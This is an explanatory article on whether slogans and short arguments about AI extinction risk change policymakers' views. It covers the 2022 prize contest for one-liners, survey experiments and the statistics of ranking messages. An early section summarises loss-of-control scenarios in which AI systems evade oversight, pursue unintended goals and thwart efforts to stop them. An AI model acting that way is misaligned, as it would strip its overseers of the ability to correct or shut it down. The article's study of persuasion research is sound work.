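# Whether short arguments and slogans about AI risk change policymakers' views

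## Policymakers, short messages and how persuasion is measured

Some AI researchers, company leaders and campaigners think that advanced AI could lead to the death of all humans, which they call extinction risk. For several years they have tried to pass this concern on to policymakers, meaning elected legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff. Much of the effort goes into one-liners (arguments or slogans of about 25 words or fewer) and framing (choosing which aspect of a subject to put first, such as jobs, extinction or competition with China). It is hard to tell whether any of this changes officials' views, partly because campaigners may count a click on a link, a change of mind, a signature or a new law as influence, and a method that can detect one of these often misses the rest.

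### The claim, and why people shorten it

The worry is usually about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. This would require three things. The systems would need abilities such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and thwarting attempts to stop them. They would need a propensity to use those abilities against people's intentions, perhaps because training had given them a goal nobody intended. And someone would have to deploy them with enough access to do serious harm. In many versions of the argument, the system is a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

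Experts disagree about how likely loss of control over AI is. Some find even human extinction plausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assessing this risk as closer to prediction than to empirical science. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, found the scenarios only weakly plausible but supported clearer concepts and better measurement to guard against both overreaction and inaction.

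The full argument about AI risk does not fit into 25 words. A line such as "AI could kill us all" states the conclusion but omits the conditions it depends on, the steps that lead to it and the disagreement about it. People shorten the argument anyway because policymakers have little time. A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI. State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*, written in 2022, gives an average of 4.4 staff for each US state legislator and 1.7 in part-time legislatures, compared with 36.7 for each member of Congress.

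Larger staffs do not seem to solve the problem. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) found that 81% of the senior congressional staff surveyed felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. Only 138 people replied, about 5% of those invited. The true share could be higher or lower, because staff with a grievance may have been keener to answer, while the most overwhelmed may not have had time.

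*Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, points out that a policymaker may have only weeks or months to champion a measure, while academic research takes years. The review gives some support to briefs, factsheets and videos but does not identify one best format. In a test of four styles of policy brief, state-level policymakers found all four understandable and credible but differed over which were useful. Even a factsheet is much longer than a slogan, so such findings apply to slogans only by analogy.

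### Five outcomes

A campaigner who emails a legislator's office about extinction risk could be hoping for any of five results.

| Outcome | Example | Where a researcher could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | An aide opens the email and clicks the link | Clicks, replies, attendance at a webinar |
| Belief | The legislator comes to think extinction from AI more likely | Answers to a survey question about probability |
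| Priority | The legislator gives AI risk time that would have gone to housing | Rankings in a survey, the office diary |
| Public stance | The legislator signs a statement, speaks in a debate or sponsors a bill | Parliamentary records, published lists of names |
| Policy | A law passes or a regulator changes a rule | The statute book, official guidance |

Researchers call signs of attention, such as clicks, "engagement", which is easy to count but weak evidence of persuasion. An aide may click because the subject line is alarming, decide that the argument is far-fetched and delete the email. The campaigner's records then include a click, but the legislator is unaffected. Another aide may find the argument convincing but work for a legislator who spends the year on farm subsidies. A legislator may even sponsor a bill that then dies. State Innovation Exchange counts 16,601 bills introduced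 in the US Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021, of which 1,229, or 7.4%, became law.

The priority people give a risk can also differ from how likely they think it is. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about AI risk. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, yet 43% put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly severe loss of human power, below 40%. More than a third of respondents must have held both views. These views are consistent, since a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could well deserve priority. An official can also believe in the danger and do nothing because no remedy looks sound. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may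 leave society exposed.

A legislator's public stance may not match what they believe. They may sign a statement to please a colleague or a party leader, or they may worry about AI risk in private and never say so.

### Research designs

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and compare their answers. A control group gets no message or a neutral one. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that because assignment is random, researchers can treat a difference in answers as the effect of the text plus random noise. No other design compares two wordings so cleanly. But respondents read the text only because the survey shows it to them, they answer minutes later, and agreeing has no consequences for them. Some respondents in both groups will have already heard the argument, which can make a message that once changed minds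 appear to have no effect. EGAP also cites work by Boas and colleagues on corruption in Brazil, in which the same kind of information had very different effects in a survey experiment and in a field experiment.

Field experiments test randomly assigned messages during people's ordinary work. Researchers might send one email to half the offices in a legislature and a different one to the rest. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, a trial with US state legislative offices, researchers sent up to 75 short emails about research over thirteen months and then measured how much legislators used research in public discourse. That outcome is close to a public stance. Clicks are much easier to collect, but they may not show whether the legislator or an intern opened the email, let alone what the reader thought of it.

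Political consultants often prefer a dial test, in which members of a focus group watch a speech or an advert and turn a dial to show approval or dislike moment by moment. The organisers learn which phrases got a reaction, but not whether anyone's opinion changed. A focus group is also usually too small to represent the wider public or legislators.

In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions before and after an event. Kestin and Soares ran one around a talk and discussion that lasted roughly an hour, so outside news is unlikely to have caused any change. But people who have just heard a speaker argue for a danger may feel some pressure to rate that danger higher, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and Soares was the speaker. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. They had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,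 and their median estimate of the risk before the talk was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The second survey came straight after the event, too soon to show whether the change lasted.

Campaigners' own records list meetings held, signatures gathered and speeches made. These records show legislators' public positions directly, and outsiders can often check the signatures. But they have no comparison group. Nobody assigned the meetings at random, legislators who agree to a meeting about AI risk may already worry about it, and no one knows how many signatories would have signed without the meeting.

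Most of these tests are easier to run on the public than on officials, so it would help to know whether the two groups react alike. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior"* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that only 19 of his 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded. The result held up when Guntermann and Lenz rechecked it, but they found that only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the citizens and only 30 on the elites. If a message moves neither group, the two will look alike, but that doesn't show how officials would respond to a message that does move the public.

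### Reading the numbers

Take an invented survey experiment with 2,000 respondents. Half read a one-liner about extinction risk and half read nothing. Afterwards 46% of the readers and 40% of the control group call AI risk a priority, so the estimated effect is 6 percentage points. A different random split of the same kind of people would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for that reason. For shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of size n₁ and n₂, the formula is:

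SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

= √[ (0.46 × 0.54)/1,000 + (0.40 × 0.60)/1,000 ] ≈ 0.022

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Researchers conventionally allow about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a range of about 2 to 10 points. The range excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the standard error rises to 7 points and the range runs from about −8 to 20. The same 6-point gap could then come from a message that helped, had no effect or backfired. Studies of officials quickly run into this problem because there are few officials. US state legislatures have 7,383 members in total, and most will not answer a survey.

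Percentage increases can also be confused with percentage-point increases. In the Harvard survey, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, an increase of 6.4 percentage points, or about 13% of the starting figure. The gap between the two measures is wider when the starting figure is low. If the share of offices that click on a link goes from 1% to 2%, it has risen by 100% but by only one percentage point, and 98% of offices still have not clicked.

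### Who is speaking

Source credibility is how informed and honest an audience thinks the speaker is. These are separate judgements, a distinction that the textbook chapter *Credibility* traces back to Aristotle. Audiences tend to judge the two differently when the warning is about AI, because many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that sell them. When a chief executive says that the technology could end humanity, a listener may take it as expert opinion or as advertising. García Martínez reports that some parliamentarians object that technology executives hype AI to attract investment.

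Busy listeners may also judge the speaker instead of the argument. Chaiken (1980) cites an experiment in which people who talked faster seemed more credible and were more persuasive, with no evidence that listeners understood them better. If officials take the same shortcut, who signed a statement could matter more than how it is worded.

A warning may be more persuasive if the speaker has to give something up to make it, because it is harder to fake. Imagine an official who thinks that half of the company insiders who might speak out are sincere and half want publicity. If both kinds would readily give an interview, the official learns nothing from seeing one, and the estimate stays at 50%. Now suppose that one in five of the sincere insiders would give up valuable shares to speak, but only one in fifty of the publicity seekers would. If someone gives up the shares, the official should put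 the chance that they are sincere at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. García Martínez uses the same logic to answer the hype objection, pointing to AI company staff who were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity.

A person's sacrifice for a belief is evidence that they hold it honestly, but not that it is right, since people do give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. It can also be hard for outsiders to judge how much someone has given up, because a person who resigns in protest, for example, may lose a salary but gain an audience.

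### Rival views of what moves officials

Many campaigners believe that short messages help get policymakers' attention. *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, an announcement of prizes for plain explanations of AI risk, argues that accessible material can shift the Overton window, the range of ideas that people are prepared to discuss seriously. García Martínez notes that legislators also need something they can repeat when a colleague or constituent asks why they care. If this is right, offices that receive a good short message should pay more attention than offices that do not, and some of that attention should later lead to belief or support.

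Sceptics of the extinction message reply that only concrete harms move people, such as a lost job, a fraud or a child hurt by a chatbot. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and a slogan about superintelligence seems unlikely to persuade that listener. If the sceptics are right, messages about everyday harms should persuade more people than messages about extinction when researchers test both in the same experiment. Even so, an official could act on fraud and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

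Events and trusted speakers may change officials' views, while wording hardly matters. Officials would be responding to an accident, a resignation or a call from somebody they know, and people would credit whichever slogan was in circulation. If so, changes of stance should cluster after incidents and around particular messengers.

On one view, interests and party determine policymakers' positions whatever anyone says. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a research summary for animal advocates, describes congressional staff who seek out science when it backs a position their office already holds. Offices without a position lack the time and trusted contacts to look for it. But according to the summary, outsiders have a better chance of being heard during the short period when an office is still forming its position. Many offices may have been at that stage on AI quite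 recently. García Martínez judged that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians in the ControlAI briefings, which ran until May 2025, were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks.

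## The 2022 prize contest for one-line arguments

In the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. The AI Safety Arguments Competition was meant to produce material for policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. Campaigners usually write slogans in private, but entrants posted hundreds of attempts on public forums, where people also argued about whether anyone should be writing them.

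### The rules

Entrants posted their arguments as comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. An entry could be a paragraph of any length or a one-liner of 25 words or fewer. One-liners did not have to be full sentences, and they could argue that the risk was real or answer a common misconception. The Center did not want arguments for particular technical fixes.

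People could enter as often as they liked and borrow from other writers if they gave the source. One entrant posted a long series of excerpts from a single paper that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote around 2006. Another used GPT-3, a language model of the time, to generate nine lines about the dangers of AI. One of these, "Machines that are smarter than us could easily become our masters," is not obviously worse than many of the human entries.

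The Center promised to judge entries by their "effectiveness and epistemic soundness", that is, whether they would persuade the audience and whether their claims and reasoning held up. It also ruled out misleading arguments. It did not explain how it would weigh effectiveness against soundness, and the two often conflict in 25 words. For example, adding "if developers fail to notice the problem in testing" to a line about extinction makes it more accurate but much less memorable.

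Each entry had to suit at least one of the three audiences, and many entrants labeled theirs with the audience they had in mind. They seem to have been guessing. One entrant advised against using a line on policymakers, saying that many of them were probably on cocaine. Another offered policymakers a line about AI becoming more dangerous than nuclear weapons within ten years, while a third kept a nuclear comparison away from them because they "may have all sorts of opinions about nukes".

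### Three lines for policymakers

One entrant asked policymakers how hard they had thought about killing the last cockroach they found at home, then wrote, "We're the cockroaches, and we are in the AI's house." The entry used all 25 words allowed.

The line works by analogy. Most readers will answer that they hardly thought about it, so they accept, before AI comes up, that a powerful creature can kill a weak one without much thought. The second sentence then puts the reader in the weak creature's position. Readers need no technical knowledge to follow the line, and a legislator could repeat it from memory.

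But the analogy assumes most of what the full argument has to prove. Cockroaches did not build humans, train them or test them before letting them into the house. AI developers do all of this with their systems, and the real dispute is over whether it will be enough. People also kill cockroaches on purpose, out of disgust, whereas the usual worry is that an AI would harm people as a side effect of pursuing something else. Another entry, a well-known line of Yudkowsky's, is closer to the actual argument: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The rest of it points out that the AI could find other uses for a person's atoms. (Cockroaches are an odd choice of victim anyway, given how well they have survived people's efforts to get rid of them.)

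Other entrants relied on authority. One entry for policymakers quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that most experts in AI think it poses "a much larger risk of human extinction than climate change". An official who knows nothing about AI can use this line, because it requires only trust in experts. It also compares an unfamiliar danger to climate change, which governments already address through ministries and treaties.

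Piper's sentence compares only the chances of extinction, but a busy listener is likely to hear that AI is the bigger problem overall. Climate change could do enormous damage without killing everyone, so even a very small chance of extinction from AI could be larger than the chance from climate change. An expert who put the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 from AI and one in 100,000 from climate change would agree with Piper's sentence, and might still want most of the money to go to climate.

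The word "most" was also hard to source. When an entrant used the same claim in a longer paragraph, another forum user doubted it. The entrant followed Piper's link to a paper that appeared only to summarise various risks, and could not find where "most" had come from. Another entry, addressed to policymakers, gave experts' average estimate of the probability of extinction this century as "10-20% (?)" (the question mark is the entrant's). The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. An average can be well above the median if some people give very high answers, so the entry may not have been far wrong, but an official who repeats a figure in a committee needs to know whether it is an average or a median.

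According to one 24-word entry, The New York Times thought in 1903 that heavier-than-air flight would take one to ten million years, "less than 10 weeks before it happened. Is AI next?" The story is surprising, and officials can easily imagine looking as foolish as the newspaper. But it is relevant only to how soon advanced AI might arrive. Aircraft did not threaten human survival, so even a perfect parallel would not show that AI is dangerous. The entrant also chose a forecast that was too pessimistic about technology. A sceptic could write an equally neat line about one that was too optimistic, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

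At least one winning entry appealed to authority by quoting Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks). Legg recalled that the idea had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier, and said that fewer people in the field rolled their eyes at it every year. The remark is decent evidence that researchers had come to take the technology seriously, but Legg was not discussing whether it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety seems to have noticed this, because it followed the quotation with its own hope that people would stop rolling their eyes at AI safety too.

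### Persuasion and truth

One LessWrong user complained that the contest sounded "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for arguments designed to convince people, true or not, offered nothing for arguments that AI risk was no big deal, and asked for one-liners. The user did not want the forum to ban it, and thought a project could involve bad habits of reasoning and still be worth doing. But people who run such projects should, in the user's view, have to put up with some complaint so that they don't do it lightly.

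The charge about truth was too strong, since the rules required sound arguments and barred misleading ones. The charge of one-sidedness is harder to answer. Eighty accurate lines can still mislead if they all support the same conclusion, and fact-checking each one will not reveal the problem. An official who read nothing else would learn that a newspaper in 1903 underestimated how soon people would fly, but not that Herbert Simon overestimated how soon machines could do human work.

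One defender of the contest wrote that if the world really was in danger and careful reasoning had failed to persuade people, it was rational to try what had worked for others. Another argued that most movements have people working full-time on slogans, and that this one was unusual only in doing it openly. A third distinguished finding out the truth from spreading it, and said the contest was clearly about spreading it.

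One user objected that the comparison with other movements could justify anything that movements commonly do, including driving out dissidents. This user doubted that the contest itself would do much harm and was more worried by the attitude behind this defence.

Spreading a conclusion without debating it is reasonable when the conclusion is well established. Here, that depended on how strongly an entrant stated it. A passage that one entrant copied from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* describes a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, in which 48% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority and 12% wanted it to have less. A line asking for more safety research therefore had considerable expert support, unlike a line announcing that AI will kill everyone.

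Another useful test is whether a line would sound just as good if AI were harmless. The cockroach line would, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, however memorable it is. A survey of researchers would probably have had different results if AI were plainly safe, so a line that accurately reports one provides some evidence about the danger.

LessWrong's moderators at first put the announcement on the front page. After the complaint they moved it to a less prominent section, because front-page posts are supposed to explain rather than persuade.

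Some users suggested changing what the contest rewarded. The original critic thought prizes for fast, memorable communication might keep most of the benefit. Another idea was to test whether people could use the ideas behind an argument after reading it. A policymaker who understands how an AI can satisfy the letter of an instruction but defeat its purpose should be able to spot the same fault in a new example, while one who is merely alarmed may not. The user who proposed this admitted that people may lose interest before they learn anything, so organisers might also have to find out which short lines make people read on.

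Someone also proposed paying for the best arguments on both sides. They thought sceptics might be more impressed if the organisers could show they had paid people to argue against them. An opponent of the idea replied that this meant buying polished rhetoric for the other side, and that the two sets of slogans might cancel each other out.

That reply is somewhat convincing for slogans but much less so for essays. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran an essay contest in 2023 and gave one of its two $50,000 first prizes to a paper arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to a critique of the "sharp left turn", a hypothesised point when an AI's abilities suddenly advance beyond the methods that kept it safe. Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that it considered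 the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. The funder wanted to learn whether it was wrong, so it had reason to pay for a strong opposing case, whereas a campaigner who wants a line to show a legislator has less use for one.

### Choosing the winners

The contest drew more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers helped select the best, and the Center's staff then reviewed and fact-checked them. In August 2022 the Center released roughly the top tenth, about 80 arguments, in random order. It had expected 20 to 40 winners but now planned to divide the prize money among all of these in varying amounts, an average of $250 each.

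A reader asked for the arguments in order of effectiveness. An organiser replied that they did not have enough data to rank the top 80 or so accurately, though some were certainly better than others. The organiser also doubted that an objective order existed, since so much depended on the audience and the speaker's point. The team had tried sorting the arguments into categories but had not found this very useful, because many fitted more than one.

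Under the original rules, the organisers were to test the arguments on each of the three audiences after the contest and collect feedback before using them for outreach. *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, which announced the results, reports no such tests, and the Center does not appear to have published any since. The contest therefore produced about 80 lines that a panel liked, but no evidence that any of them had changed a policymaker's mind.

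The Center warned that outreach could backfire, stressed that speakers should know their audience, and asked anyone planning to use the arguments publicly to contact it first. In the same announcement, it offered another $20,000, at $2,000 per winner, for explanations that a newcomer could absorb in under half an hour. This was closer to what the critics on LessWrong had wanted, but it may not have been a response to them, since the Center had planned a second contest for longer material from the start.

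The organizers could have tested the entries on a small audience. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from those who had published at major conferences, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. The researchers preferred technical pieces aimed at their own field to philosophical ones. A sample of 28 is enough to show a broad preference like this. But people can like a text without changing their minds because of it, and legislators may well prefer philosophical pieces to technical ones.

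### Can a panel spot a persuasive line?

Without a test, the contest depended on its judges' sense of what persuades people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how persuasive 172 written messages on 21 political issues were to members of the public, and asked political practitioners and laypeople to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. In AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, Kalla concludes that people who write such messages have "fairly poor intuitions about which messages people will find persuasive".

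There is little reason to think that 29 volunteers did better. If they came mainly from the community that ran the contest, they may have done worse, because people who have worried about AI for years can find it hard to imagine hearing the argument for the first time.

Still, the study doesn't show that the panel was useless. Practitioners had supplied the 172 messages, so the worst had probably been filtered out already. The contest entries were much rougher, and included off-topic career advice and a line telling readers to work on AI safety unless they wanted to be a paper clip. Most panels could reject entries like these. Judges can also assess soundness by reading carefully and checking facts, without predicting anyone's reaction. A panel could plausibly cut 800 entries to 80 that were clear and defensible. It probably could not have told which of the 80 worked best, and the Center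 was right not to claim otherwise. Open Philanthropy was similarly frank about the later essay contest, writing that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

Part of the trouble is that the arguments may differ little in how persuasive they are. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, studied 146 experiments that US political campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a platform for testing adverts. The experiments covered 617 adverts from 51 campaigns and had more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the platform's complete archive, so they did not have to rely on results selected for publication. Some adverts persuaded more than others, but the differences were small.

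A small advantage can be valuable to a campaign that shows its advert to millions of voters, which is why rich campaigns pay for testing. It is worth much less to a group with a few hundred officials on its list. The average effect may also be small. Hewitt (2022) notes in *What's at stake in political messaging?* that studies often find only "minimal effects" from campaigns that spend heavily on persuasion.

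### What it would take to rank 80 lines

Suppose that the Center had gone ahead with a test. Each person reads one line and then marks how worried they are about AI on a scale from 0 to 100. People differ a lot, so assume a standard deviation of 25 points, which means that about two thirds of the answers fall within 25 points of the average. The organisers want to be able to detect a difference of 2 points between two lines. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the lines are equally good, and they want an 80% chance of noticing a real 2-point difference. The number of readers each line needs is:

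n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Testing 80 lines would take 196,000 people in total.

Even this would not give a reliable ranking. Eighty lines make 3,160 pairs, and with a 5% false-alarm rate about 158 of them would appear to differ even if all the lines were equally good. The organisers could set a stricter threshold to keep the risk of even one false alarm in the whole ranking at 5%, but they would then need about 8,300 readers per line, or some 665,000 people. That may be more than took part in all 146 campaign experiments.

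There are far too few policymakers for this test. Even if 7,300 of the 7,383 US state legislators took part, which would never happen, each line would have about 91 readers, and the test could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

The organisers might decide to skip the significance tests and simply announce the line with the highest score. This would be worse than it sounds. Suppose that the lines' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, so that most lines are within a point or so of the average. With 91 readers, the standard error of each line's score is 25/√91, or about 2.6 points. The measured scores would therefore spread out much more than the true effects:

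√(1² + 2.6²) ≈ 2.8 points

The highest of 80 such scores usually lies about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the apparent winner would lead by about 2.4 × 2.8, or nearly 7 points. Most of that is luck. The share of the lead that is real is the true variance divided by the total variance:

1² / (1² + 2.6²) ≈ 0.13

On average, then, the winning line would be less than 1 point better than a typical line. The best of the 80 lines would be about 2.4 points better than a typical line, but the test would usually pick a different one. With more readers, the winner's measured lead would be smaller, and more of it would reflect a real difference.

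| Readers per line | People needed for 80 lines | Apparent winner's lead over the average | Part of the lead that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 7,300 | 6.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 500 | 40,000 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 2,450 | 196,000 | 2.7 points | 2.2 points |

A campaigner who hears that one slogan beat 79 others by 7 points should therefore ask how many people read it.

If a panel first cut the 80 lines to four, 7,300 legislators would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 points between any two of those lines. Alternatively, the organisers could divide the 80 lines into analogies, appeals to authority and precedents, and compare the three kinds. Each kind would have more than 2,400 readers, and the test could detect a gap of roughly 2 points between kinds. This would also be more useful than finding a single winning line, since campaigners could write new lines of the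 kind that worked. But somebody would have to classify each line, which the Center had already found awkward.

A study would not be able to recruit 40,000 legislators. It is more practical to test many lines on the public, where a sample of that size is expensive but possible, and then test the best few on officials. This makes sense only if messages about AI risk change the public's views at all, and if officials react to them in roughly the same way.

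## Surveys that show the public an argument for extinction risk

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested short arguments about AI risk on the public for AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They had summarized ten arguments that AI threatens humanity, and were curious whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince other people. The results were "very confusing," according to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky*, so they ran four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round.

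### Ten arguments and one about music

Each participant first said how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the opening question again. The arguments were short chains of premises. The versions in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* range from 23 to about 80 words, so most are closer to a paragraph than a slogan.

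| Argument | Gist | Success at raising estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | Among the best |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | Among the best |
| Speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Among the best |
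| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle |
| Inferiority | AI will decide things better than people, who will hand over most decisions and lose control | Middle |
| Black boxes | Developers do not understand how AI works inside, so powerful systems may do great unintended harm | Among the worst |
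| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify the kind of competition that hurts everyone | Among the worst |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects tend to bring large risks | Among the worst |
| Expert opinion | The median expert in several groups puts the chance at roughly 0.4% to 5% | The worst |

With 500 people spread over eleven texts, each text had only about 45 readers, and about nine of them would have raised their estimates. That is far too few to rank the arguments reliably. Arguments about people misusing AI or failing to keep up with it did better than arguments about machines with goals of their own, and this broad pattern may be more reliable. But Grace and Young seem to have noticed it after seeing the results, and patterns are easy to find that way.

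The eleventh text was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of the risk but third from the top for being compelling. Perhaps readers meant that it was a good argument about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Asking people which slogans they find convincing may therefore be a poor way for campaigners to choose them.

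The expert-opinion argument may have failed simply because many participants already thought the risk of extinction was higher than experts did. Before reading anything, participants gave a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 20%, trusts experts and learns that they say 5% or less should lower their estimate. A campaigner who quotes the same figure could likewise reassure an official who had feared a higher risk.

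### Adding the other side

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. For example, AI Impacts lists the objection to the second-species argument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to have dominated them. Grace and Young report answers from 40 people in that round, of whom 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would have happened about once in 80 tries.

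Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall. In the main round, which also had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points (the post says "1.3%", which presumably means points). In a group of 500, about 100 people would have raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had a small effect or none.

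Becoming less worried after reading an argument for a danger can be reasonable. Many people have seen the idea of AI destroying humanity in films and headlines, but few have seen the counterarguments, so these may have been the only new information for them. Readers may also infer that the claim is disputed simply because objections are included. One reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might help to separate these explanations. Grace and Young made the change between rounds instead of assigning the counterarguments at random, so something else about the first round could also have caused the reversal.

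The result matters to campaigners even if its cause is uncertain. A one-liner is too short to include the other side, but a legislator who repeats it will probably hear the other side from a colleague or a lobbyist. A survey that shows only the argument cannot measure how hearing the other side then affects people's views.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Grace and Young also varied how people gave their answers. With a slider, people changed their answers much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. With buttons that covered ranges such as 5–25%, they changed their answers about as often as with a text box. This surprised Grace and Young, since someone who goes from 10% to 20% would type a new number but press the same button.

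Before reading any argument, respondents also gave much lower estimates when they answered using buttons. Young attributes this to the buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers seem more acceptable.

Grace and Young then had to turn the buttons back into numbers, for which they used something like the geometric mean of each range. Suppose that a person moves from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button:

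- geometric means: √(1 × 5) ≈ 2.2% and √(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2%, a rise of 9 points
- ordinary midpoints: 3% and 15%, a rise of 12 points

The same click counts for a third more under the second rule. Such choices matter when the average change is only 1.3 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the answer format had a far larger effect. When it asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their own answer as "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples probably pulled people towards tiny chances, just as a percentage scale may pull them towards whole numbers. Either way, most respondents do not seem to have had a settled estimate.

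Surveys can still compare two messages if everyone answers in the same format, since the format then affects both groups. The probabilities people give are much less trustworthy. If a survey finds that Americans put the chance of AI catastrophe at 24%, that figure depends partly on the answer format.

Researchers can find larger effects by asking people how much their own views have changed. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, and 52% became "moderately or much more concerned" about catastrophic risks from AI. That wording suggests that readers rated their own change of mind. People who have just read an alarming article can easily report being more concerned without knowing how concerned they were before. In the main AI Impacts round, only 20% of people gave a higher number the second time, though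 the texts and questions were too different for a strict comparison.

Grace and Young called their work a "small and scrappy poll" for their own understanding, done without careful analysis or error checking.

### The Harvard book event

Kestin and Soares found a larger shift in the survey they ran at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

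Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by 6.4 points. The median makes the change look bigger because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The next midpoint above 50% was 70%, so a few people near the middle of the group's estimates were enough to raise the median by 20 points.

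Newcomers moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if the event taught people something, since those who already knew the arguments had less to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Some of the pattern may therefore have arisen because people impressed by a new argument decided they had known little before, while those who weren't impressed felt they had heard it all already.

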